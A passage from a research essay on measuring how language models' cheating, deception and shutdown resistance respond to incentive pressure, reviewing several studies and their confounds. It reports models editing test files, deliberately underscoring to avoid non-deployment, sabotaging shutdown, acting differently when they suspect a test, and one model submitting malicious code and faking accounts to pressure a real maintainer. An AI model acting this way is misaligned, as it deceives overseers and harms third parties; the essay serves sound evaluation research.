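Only the loan was set numerically, at 10%, 50% or 90% of the firm's bank balance. All ten models were less likely to hand over money at 90% than at 50%. Seven were also clearly less likely to do so at 50% than at 10%, and an eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, may have been. The effects were small, and equal increases in the loan did not have equal effects. GPT-4o's log-odds of misconduct fell by 0.27 from 10% to 50% and by 0.66 from 50% to 90%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the falls were 0.38 and 0.27. A larger loan puts more of the customers' money at risk,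 so it works more like a deterrent to misconduct than a reward for it.

Expected profit had a much larger effect. Changing the forecast from a flat market to a big price rise increased the log-odds of misconduct by about 5.2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard errors were about 0.03 to 0.05, so chance can't explain the differences between models. These differences are a model-by-incentive interaction, though only within one story.

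Two Claude models show the same pattern as in PropensityBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had similar baseline misconduct rates, 76% and 78%. Telling them that the industry was regulated, with severe penalties for misusing customers' funds, multiplied the odds of misconduct by about 0.02 for Sonnet and 0.6 for Haiku. Applied to the baselines, these multipliers would lower Sonnet's rate to about 6% and Haiku's only to about 68%.

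Biancotti and colleagues also measured how well the seven features together predicted each model's decisions, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the model's average rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.07. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to be more predictable, perhaps because they understood the prompts better. If so, a more capable model could look more sensitive to incentives when it only understands the prompts better.

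The direction of these effects is weaker evidence than their size. Biancotti and colleagues revised the prompts on GPT-4o mini until most of them had the effects that economic theory predicts, so that model's results unsurprisingly matched the theory. The other nine models were a fairer test, and their results mostly matched the theory too.

Internal audits were the exception, because no wording that Biancotti and colleagues tried gave the expected result in most models. Saying that the firm had no audits should have made misconduct more tempting, but it lowered the misconduct rate in all ten models compared with saying nothing. Saying that auditors might ask questions raised the rate in several of them. Biancotti and colleagues suspect that the models expected to answer for losing money rather than for taking it. If so, the prospect of an audit gave the models a reason to save the firm by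 any means, and the researchers had the direction of that incentive backwards.

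## Do models respond to the incentive itself or to how it is described?

Researchers intend a prompt to offer or threaten something, but the model receives only the text. A sentence about a deadline can change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to what it would gain by cheating. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, the prospect of an audit made several models misbehave more, which may be an example. A rising response curve has at least four possible explanations.

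Suppose Model A cheats more as the engineer tightens a deadline. It may be weighing what cheating would achieve, since deleting the test gets the repair accepted on time. It may be following an implied instruction, because someone who insists on shipping within the hour seems to want a quick fix. It may be continuing a familiar story, since language models learn from many accounts of desperate people cutting corners. Or it may be reacting to particular words, such as "urgent", that often appeared near careless code in its training data.

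The engineer can test these explanations by changing one feature of the prompt and keeping the rest the same. The table shows how each change should affect Model A's cheating.

| Change to the prompt | Weighs outcomes | Follows an implied instruction | Continues a story | Reacts to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the test no longer gets the repair accepted | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |
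| The manager adds "no shortcuts, please" | Little change | Large fall | Some fall | Little change |
| A dry note replaces a dramatic email with the same facts | Little change | Little change | Large fall | Some change |
| Synonyms replace the emphatic words | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large change |

A model may do several of these things at once. Wording clearly has some effect, since some models used PropensityBench's forbidden tool more often when it had a bland name, even though its function stayed the same.

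### Twelve features varied independently

Järviniemi and colleagues designed *Propensity Inference* to measure many such changes at once. They placed 23 models from four developers in 11 simulated workplaces, each with an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, their term for acting alone in a way that people would disapprove of. For example, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant, and a spam filter could discard a security alert about AI. The 11 settings are variations on six basic scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 11 unrelated settings would.

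The study varied 12 factors independently. Six are "strategic", meaning an agent pursuing a goal would have reason to consider them.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether the model's goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
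| Whether the model faces replacement or another threat | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether someone will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the act would have its intended effect | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Label on its reasoning |

The researchers collected 628,653 runs. They registered their questions and analysis in advance and list their departures from the plan, which were minor, such as dropping three models that cost too much to run.

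### Why the study reports changes instead of rates

The main results are changes in the odds of misbehaviour, because a rate alone has too many possible explanations. If a model interferes with its own shutdown in 30% of runs, it may be protecting itself, or the prompt may be strange enough to produce almost any behaviour. Removing the threat of shutdown would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that was protecting itself should then interfere less.

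When a newer model rarely interferes with its shutdown, the low rate is ambiguous too. Its developer may have made it less protective of itself or just taught it to leave established procedures alone. A model taught only to leave procedures alone might still resist a threat that didn't look like a shutdown procedure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases where interference can change the outcome with cases where it can't, since only a self-protective model has a reason to treat them differently.

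Rates also reflect how hard the researchers worked to find misbehaviour. In this study, they tried about a dozen changes in some settings before any misbehaviour appeared, but only a couple in others.

### Circular analysis

Searching for a prompt that produces misbehaviour and then using the same prompt to explain the misbehaviour is called circular analysis. It can create a large effect from nothing. Suppose a threat has no effect on a model, but the exact text does. One version of the prompt in ten happens to produce misbehaviour in 20% of runs, and the other nine produce it in 1%. A researcher rewrites the threatening version until the rate reaches 20%, then deletes the threat. If the deletion changes the text enough to count as a fresh draw, the expected rate is:

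*0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%*

The threat appears to have made misbehaviour seven times as common, although all of the difference comes from how the researcher chose the wording.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of factors, so a revision had to raise misbehaviour across the whole mixture, including runs without a threat. But goal conflict was present in 75% of runs and misbehaviour would have succeeded in 85%, so the revisions may have worked best under those two conditions and exaggerated the conditions' effects.

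That bias probably doesn't explain the study's largest effects. It should have exaggerated the effect of whether the act would work at least as much as the effect of goal conflict, yet whether the act would work made little difference. Testing revisions this way makes comparisons within the study fairer, but it doesn't make the settings realistic, because the researchers still chose them for producing misbehaviour.

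### What changed the models' behaviour

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's wishes, telling the model to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people.

Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each model in each setting, 253 in all, and checked the direction of each clear effect. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they raised misbehaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. The direction was less consistent for threats to the model and for statements about whether people could read its reasoning. It was even less consistent for oversight and for whether the act would work, and these two factors also had a clear effect less often.

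To compare the two groups of factors, the study measured how much each improved the regression's predictions:

*strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C*

*A* is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, *B* from the non-strategic factors alone, and *C* from all 12 together. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the strategic share is 55%. The formula averages what the strategic factors add when they enter the regression first and what they add when they enter last. For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and most models were between 30% and 70%.

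This half is the strategic share of what the regression explained, not of the models' misbehaviour. In the few cases that the researchers checked, even a regression with extra factors captured only about half of the predictable variation. The share also depends on the choice of factors. The date and the reasoning label, for example, had very little effect, and replacing them with stronger changes of wording would have lowered the strategic share.

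The label matters even more for giving the model a goal, which the study counts as strategic even though one of its goal prompts instructs the model to prioritise practical outcomes over abstract principles. A model that only followed instructions would respond to that prompt, and to the instructions about misaligned behaviour and independence, so three of the four largest effects fit the second explanation in the table well. Goal conflict is harder to classify because several paragraphs of workplace messages set it up, which change both the model's reasons and the story.

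More capable models tended to respond more to goal conflict. The effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models, partly because of a setting where a user asks an assistant to send an email about an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models almost always acted as the user wanted when there was no goal conflict, but when there was, they often asked for clarification before sending the email, which counted as unsanctioned because of the delay. Asking may have been good judgement, so a strong response to goal conflict does not always mean a model is worse.

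GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the 11 settings, which left the researchers very little to analyse. In the remaining setting, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 30% of runs, but the researchers note that some of these failures may come from confusion about the task. A slope estimated from that setting could therefore measure how the factors affect GPT-5's understanding of the task instead of its willingness to misbehave.

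There was some evidence for the other two explanations. Some Gemini and Llama models, when working as messaging assistants, wrote extra messages like the ones in the prompt, as if continuing a document. The label on the model's reasoning hardly mattered, but one label common in published safety tests had a small effect on the most capable group. Irrelevant material was associated with more misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's and almost no change in Google's.

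### Does it matter whether the act would work?

The most direct test of the first explanation is to vary whether cheating would work, which corresponds to *p<sub>cheat</sub>* in the formula for an incentive. If cheating can't help, raising the stakes gives a model no reason to cheat, so a model that responds to incentives should mostly stop cheating.

*Propensity Inference* varied this factor in all 11 settings and found only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions.

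That evidence is weaker because some of the cues were subtle. One was a notice that emails to outside addresses might wait hours for review, which made leaking information less useful. A model could easily miss the notice or not realize what it implied, but it could hardly miss paragraphs of argument about the company's direction. Models do sometimes take usefulness into account, since they used the shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study less when it was useless, but that shortcut was permitted.

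"Incentive-sensitivity" is a provisional name for the slope, which directly measures sensitivity to text that describes an incentive. To find out how much of the slope depends on consequences, the engineer could measure Model A's curve twice, once when deleting the test would get the repair accepted and once when the prompt states plainly that someone will restore the test before deciding whether to accept the repair. Suppose the slopes are 0.50 and 0.35. Then 0.15 of the original slope depends on what cheating would achieve, and the other 0.35 comes from something else in the prompt.

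The main regression in *Propensity Inference* can't show whether threats matter more when the act would work, because it estimates one effect for each factor regardless of the others. The researchers published their transcripts, so someone else could add an interaction term to test this. The result would still depend on whether the models understood the cue.

Why the curve rises matters when the prompts change, though a company that always uses the same prompts may not care. A model that weighs outcomes may cheat when a real incentive is strong but described plainly. A model that continues stories may behave well in that case but badly during an emotional argument over something trivial.

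### How much the wording matters

Researchers can measure the effect of wording by keeping the type of pressure the same and changing how they express it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) did this in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They chose factual questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then contradicted the model and counted how often it adopted a specific false answer. They used their standard contradiction and 12 other templates. Two writers each wrote six of these templates, and both finished before seeing any responses.

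Compared with the standard contradiction, the new templates lowered the rate of adopting the false answer by an average of 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8B DeepSeek model. The standard deviations across templates ranged from 8 to 13 points. For Qwen, individual templates ranged from 22 points below the standard one to 8 points above it.

Each model had only 23 to 37 suitable questions, so part of this spread may come from the particular questions. Qwen's results, for instance, range from eight fewer false answers to three more, out of 36. The average shift is better evidence, because both writers' templates lowered the rate in all three models. Contradicting a model about a fact also differs from giving it a reason to cheat, so wording might matter more or less for incentives.

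If wording affects cheating about as much, using only one prompt at each pressure level is risky. Model A cheats in 29% of runs at level 6 and 40% at level 7. If each level had its own wording, and differences in wording shifted the cheating rate with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two levels would appear in the wrong order about one time in five, however many runs the engineer made. With 12 wordings at each level, the averages would almost never be in the wrong order.

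Translation is another way to change the words while keeping the incentive. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) compared seven models on software tasks in Chinese and English, under neutral, reward and pressure conditions. Overall deception rates were similar in the two languages, but some models' rates differed greatly. For those models, a curve measured in English might not apply in Chinese.

The effect of changing the story is harder to interpret when the measure is crude. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) put models in a game that rewarded lying and changed the names of the teams. All 38 models lied at least once when the teams were "Fascist" and "Liberal", and so did all six models tested with "Snails" and "Slugs". Political names were therefore not necessary for lying. But a model that lies in 5% of runs has a 92% chance of lying at least once in 50 runs, so measuring whether a model ever lies could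 miss a large change in how often it lies.

Other experiments change the incentive and its description together. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses an object and answers questions about it. The researchers then copy the conversation into several branches and ask in each whether a different object is the one it chose. If the model says no in every branch, it has contradicted itself. Under a threat of shutdown, Qwen 3 235B did this in 42% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27% and GPT-4o in none. The threat raises the stakes, but it also introduces a familiar story about an AI trying to survive, so the models could be responding to the incentive or to how it is described.

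In the tool-use tasks of *DecepEval* (2026), cues about possible gains produced the highest deception rates in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. Models may be more sensitive to gains than to losses, or the difference may come from how the researchers wrote the two sets of prompts, since nothing establishes that the gains and the pressure were equally strong.

*Under Pressure*, the study of emotional framing in small models, is weak evidence about the effect of wording. It ran a 0.8B model only 20 times under each of eight framings, on four impossible coding tasks. The "pressure" framing produced signs of a shortcut in 11 runs, compared with three for urgency, two for a threat and none for a calm message. With so few runs, a difference between three and none could easily be chance.

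The scoring in *Under Pressure* also made that result more likely. It searched the model's answers for phrases such as "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", and the pressure message contained both phrases, so a model that repeated the message would count as taking a shortcut. Under a stricter measure, which counted only answers that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, there were three cases in 20. The pressure message also said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so if the effect is real, the simplest explanation is that the model acted on that permission.

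### Facts and instructions in the Mythos 5 incident

In a July 2026 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

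*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. The researchers ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

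The clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of 16. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The simplest way to check a pressure scale is to ask a model, in a separate run, what would happen if it took each option. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model uses the fact when it acts, since Mythos 5 could often give the right answer and still act as if it were false. A wrong answer is still a good reason to doubt the scale.

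When the researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. That is too many for such a plain instruction, but the one prohibition had far more effect than 16 facts about the target. The contrast fits a model that responds more to instructions than to consequences. The comparison is imperfect because the first rate was already at the ceiling, where a modest effect of the facts would be hard to see.

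Whether the maintainer was real should have mattered even to a model that cared only about the exercise, since attacking an unrelated person was unlikely to produce the data it needed. Mythos 5 often avoided this problem by reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion encourages it, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test that.

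Mythos 5 did respond to obstacles. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that when it didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 and several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5 may therefore consider whether an attack is feasible but give little weight to whom it would hurt. That would explain why facts about the victim didn't stop it, although a model's stated reasons are uncertain evidence of what caused its behaviour.

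Other models behaved differently when started from the same points. Across ten models, 42% of the replays with clarifications continued the attack, but Opus 5.5 never continued it. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

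### When the model suspects a test

A prompt can also change behaviour by making a model suspect that it is being tested. The model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test of its honesty, but worse if it thinks the people and systems around it are fake, because then nobody would get hurt. A measured rate can therefore be too low or too high.

Both possibilities arise in AISI's 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models suggested they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real tools.

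The main danger for a response curve is that the model's suspicion of being tested increases with pressure. In *Propensity Inference*, threats and goal conflicts generally made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to mention being tested, though they at most doubled the odds. Oversight and whether the misbehaviour would succeed had effects of similar size. Each of these factors could therefore affect misbehaviour both directly and by changing how suspicious the model is.

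Suppose Model A's true curve is the one in the worked example, but it never cheats when it suspects a test. At level 0 it suspects one in 5% of runs, and the odds of suspicion double with every two levels. The observed cheating rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of runs without suspicion:

| Pressure level | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without suspicion | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% |
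| Runs with suspicion | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| Observed cheating | 2% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 29% | 28% |

The observed curve looks much like the true one up to level 4, then flattens and dips slightly at the end. An analyst could easily conclude that Model A cheats at most about 29% of the time, although it would cheat in 75% of real situations at level 10. If Model A instead cheated more often when it thought the situation was fake, growing suspicion would make the observed curve steeper than the true one.

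Removing the runs in which the model mentions a test wouldn't reliably correct this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared a signal in the internal activity of six open models with what the models wrote. Given a test prompt and an ordinary user's prompt, the signal at its best ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time in every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts didn't state any awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the signal and such statements stayed below 0.19.

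That signal may reflect differences in style, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations. Still, the fact that a model doesn't mention being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't detected signs of a test. Filtering out runs that mention tests can also introduce bias. If a model mentions tests mostly in scenarios that look dangerous, the high-pressure runs that remain will tend to come from milder scenarios.

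It is better to prevent suspicion from rising with pressure in the first place. The engineer can write the zero-pressure prompt with as much drama and detail as the high-pressure one, so that only the incentive changes. They can also vary signs of a test, such as implausible names or conveniently placed evidence, independently of pressure and see whether the slope changes. If the curve flattens at high pressure only when those signs are present, the flattening is probably a reaction to the test.

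## Does the curve hold when the conversation changes or the model has to act?

A person's impatience for money changes so little over a year that psychologists treat it as a trait. If a model's response to pressure is also a trait, it should be much the same at the start of a conversation as in the middle, and a model that refuses shortcuts when asked about them should also refuse them when it has a task to finish. Murat Ozer and Isaac Kofi Nti tested both predictions in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, using theories from criminology, where researchers have long argued over whether lasting traits or situations cause crime.

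In their first study, Ozer and Nti asked seven models questions in 2,310 conversations. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In their second study, they gave models coding tasks to carry out. They wrote down their predictions for the first study before collecting its data, and publicly registered their predictions and analysis plan for the second. Most of what they learned about differences between models comes from exploratory analyses they added after seeing results.

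### Impatience for money

The first study used a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The answers give a discount rate, *k*:

*value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)*

A higher *k* means more impatience. At a *k* of 0.002, $100 in 30 days is worth about $94 today. Without pressure, all seven models were patient, with median *k* values between 0.0003 and 0.006.

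The pressure wording was an instruction to the model to think of itself as under pressure and answer honestly. It raised *k* 2.8-fold at the start of a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up, after the model had already answered the questions once. For a model with a starting *k* of 0.002, the $100 would then be worth about $86 in the first case and $57 in the second. The first round of answers in the longer conversations matched the answers in fresh ones, so the difference arose at the follow-up.

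Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. That is plausible, especially since asking for honest answers to the same questions implies that the first answers weren't honest. But they never repeated the questions without the pressure wording, so they can't tell how much effect repetition has on its own. If repetition alone raised *k* about 4.5-fold, it would account for the whole difference between the follow-up and the fresh conversation.

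In fresh conversations, the pressure wording affected Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus, but not GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet. Another prompt described repeated failure, criticism and frustration without using the word "pressure". It raised *k* only 1.4-fold, and the effect disappeared when Ozer and Nti removed questionnaires in which a model gave the same letter for every answer. The models may have responded more to being told they were under pressure than to the description of a stressful situation.

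On a logarithmic scale, the effect is only about two-fifths as large in a fresh conversation as in a follow-up. PropensityBench sends all twelve of its pressure messages as follow-ups, so some of the rise in its curves may come from the follow-up format. The size of the effect could be quite different there, since PropensityBench measures misconduct rather than impatience for money.

### Shortcuts in hypothetical dilemmas

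In the same study, each model answered 200 dilemmas about what it would do at work. Each dilemma had an honest option and a shortcut, such as skipping a failing test to make the results look clean, or quietly using computing capacity that another team had reserved. Each model answered half of the dilemmas as itself and half after being told to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation.

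An earlier version of the dilemmas had produced only two shortcuts in 136 answers, so Ozer and Nti made the shortcuts less clearly wrong. Answering as themselves, the models still chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 answers. Answering with human-like impulses, they chose a shortcut in 64 of 700 answers, and each step up in pressure raised the odds by 40% (95% interval 11% to 75%), a log-odds slope of about 0.34 per step.

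The five steps were no pressure, time pressure, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. These are different kinds of pressure, and the slope assumes that they are in the right order and evenly spaced, which the study does not establish.

The slope also describes very few models. DeepSeek and Qwen gave 63 of the 65 shortcut answers, Gemini gave the other two, and the remaining four models never chose a shortcut. DeepSeek's shortcut rate rose from 5 in 20 with no pressure to 13 in 20 under a threat of shutdown.

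DeepSeek may have been playing a stressed human rather than responding to an incentive. When it chose shortcuts, its answers read like human accounts of wrongdoing. In one dilemma, it wrote that "a one-day delay seems minor compared to my own survival". These answers contained an average of 3.2 excuses of the kinds criminologists have catalogued in offenders, such as denying responsibility or pleading necessity, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. Ozer and Nti had registered a prediction of this pattern before coding the answers.

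### Coding tasks with a faulty test

The second study follows the design of *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specifications. A program can then pass every test only by breaking its specification. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small tasks of this sort, each with four correct tests and one faulty test. One task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F.

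The instructions told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted the model as cheating if it edited the test file or changed its program to pass the faulty test.

The registered experiment covered five models and 600 attempts. Each model attempted every task six times, once under each combination of pressure (none, repeated failure or a threat of shutdown) and notice (with or without a statement that a human auditor would review every file change). Ozer and Nti later added 240 exploratory attempts with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3.

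| Model | All attempts | Without audit notice | With audit notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 40 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 41 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 58 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (exploratory) | 83 of 120 (69%) | 57 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
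| Gemini 3.6 Flash (exploratory) | 120 of 120 (100%) | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Across the five registered models, pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76% (p = 0.046) and the audit notice lowered them by 40% (p = 0.060). These were two of four registered predictions, and testing more predictions makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three and so on, without letting a later value fall below an earlier one. It raised both p-values to 0.093, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the study did not confirm either effect.

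### Who responds to an audit notice?

The notice cut cheating from 97% to 75% in GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% in Kimi, but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek or Qwen, so an average over all the models would describe none of them well.

Comparing the effects directly is a better test of whether two models differ than finding a clear effect in one and none in the other. The notice lowered the log-odds of cheating by about 2.3 for GPT-5.6, 3.2 for Kimi and 0.15 for DeepSeek, and raised them by 0.08 for Qwen. By a rough calculation from the counts, DeepSeek's effect differs from GPT-5.6's by about 2.4 standard errors and from Kimi's by about 4. This is fairly good evidence that the incentive's effect depends on the model, although Ozer and Nti looked for the differences only after seeing the data.

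DeepSeek and Qwen do seem to have registered the notice. When DeepSeek cheated, it considered detection in its reasoning in 53% of attempts with the notice, up from 18% without it. For Qwen, the share rose from 17% to 62%. In one of these attempts, Qwen edited the test file after preparing a defence for an audit, reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary.

The audit notice deterred GPT-5.6 but not DeepSeek or Qwen, though the models' answers in the first study suggested the opposite. When GPT-5.6 refused shortcuts in the role of a stressed human in that study, it gave moral reasons in 88 of 100 answers and never relied on the fear of being caught. DeepSeek relied mainly on that fear, or on damage to its standing, in 17 of its refusals, and Qwen did so in 36.

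### Failure and the threat of shutdown

GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen together cheated in 68% of attempts with no pressure, 86% after repeated failure and 67% under a threat of shutdown. The registered test combined failure and the threat into one "pressure" condition, which diluted the strong effect of failure because the threat had no effect.

These three rates also show how much a slope depends on the order of the steps. The first study ranks failure below the threat of shutdown, and in that order a straight line through the log-odds has a slope of about −0.02 per step. If the threat is ranked below failure instead, the slope is 0.53. A report on the same attempts could therefore conclude that pressure has no effect or a substantial one, depending on the order.

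Ozer and Nti suggest that models may recognise a threat of shutdown as a sign of a test, while repeated criticism looks like ordinary work. They tried to code signs of this recognition in the first study, but the coding was too unreliable to interpret.

A real failure may also affect a model more than one described in a prompt. Gerson and Aditya, in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (2026), had models play a larger version of tic-tac-toe that they could win by tampering with the game. o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. When the prompt only told them the result of a practice game, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. In ImpossibleBench, giving models several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks. A pressure scale that describes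 failures in a sentence may therefore understate how much a model cheats after a long run of real ones.

### Models at 0% or 100%

The results show that the two Claude models rarely cheat on these tasks and that Gemini nearly always does, but they don't show how sensitive any of the three is to pressure. The Claude models never cheated and Gemini always did, so their curves are flat, but each model faced a given pressure level only 40 times. By the 3/n rule, no cheating in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. A Claude model's rate could therefore rise from 0.1% to 7% without the model cheating once in the sample. That is a rise of more than 4 in log-odds, larger than Kimi's response to the audit notice. Gemini's rate could similarly rise from 93% to 99.9% while it cheated on every attempt in the sample.

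More runs would help, and so would a task with a better honest option. Gerson and Aditya found that when models could only cheat or lose, they cheated almost never or almost always. They then let models exchange points for a hint that gave the best move. A win added 10 points and a loss subtracted 1. As hints required more points, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer of them relative to how often they cheated, and the trend was roughly linear.

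When a hint cost 11 points, a model that bought one and won ended with −1 point, the same as if it had lost, and these three models almost never bought one. Three weaker models often still did, so either they were not pursuing points or they could not work out that the hint was worthless. The price in points is a rare incentive with a meaningful unit, because the model's stated goal is to score points. However, there were only 20 runs at each price, and the published ratio leaves out runs in which a model neither cheated nor bought a hint.

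A model that cared only about points would have cheated however many points a hint required, because cheating required none. These models bought hints that required few points, which suggests that something else counted against cheating, though Gerson and Aditya don't know what.

### Clearer instructions

After the registered run, a colleague's review led Ozer and Nti to try changing the instructions. The change is two sentences long, though they describe it as one. It told the model that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and that the model should leave the test failing and explain the conflict rather than change its code to fit the test. It also said that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome.

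With the new text, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, half with no pressure and half after repeated failure. In the matching attempts without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. Those five may have been responding to an incentive, or they may just have been unsure which instruction took priority.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reached a similar result in a different test. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had found that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. In Google DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to allow the shutdown and did so immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt stated that this instruction took priority over everything else, the model complied every time, even after learning that a newer model would replace it. Google DeepMind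 concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation.

A reader of that article objected that the model may still have had a reason to resist but given more weight to a direct order. The two explanations predict different response curves. If the model was only confused, clear instructions should keep the misbehaviour rate near zero however strong the incentive becomes. If an order outweighs the incentive, the order should raise the threshold, and a strong enough incentive should bring the misbehaviour back. Ozer and Nti tested the new text at only two pressure levels, and the rate was 0% at both, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

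Besides settling which instruction comes first, their new text forbids the exact form of cheating that most of the models had used. It also makes an honest report acceptable, which weakens the incentive because honest work no longer has to end in failure. In the formula for an incentive, *p<sub>honest</sub>* rises from zero to nearly one. *Why Did My Model Do That* cautions that it is hard to know what a change to a prompt has changed. Ozer and Nti could separate the three effects by testing the statement of priority, the prohibition and the permission to report one at a time.

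ImpossibleBench shows that models can cheat much less when they have an acceptable alternative. On its harder tasks, which involve several files of real software, letting models stop and flag a problem for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Clearer wording was less reliable. The strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of ImpossibleBench tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found that a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54% on the harder tasks. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Ozer and Nti's new text, which worked on 20 small tasks, may therefore not work on larger ones.

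The best evidence for confusion comes from changes that don't forbid anything. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a test in which a model that scored above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs, although it could score nearly 100%. Its reasoning suggested it thought the developers wanted a low score. Two rewrites of the materials, meant to correct that impression, cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, and neither included an instruction to do its best. But both also moved or labelled the passage about the consequences so that it seemed less relevant to the model, which may have weakened the incentive too.

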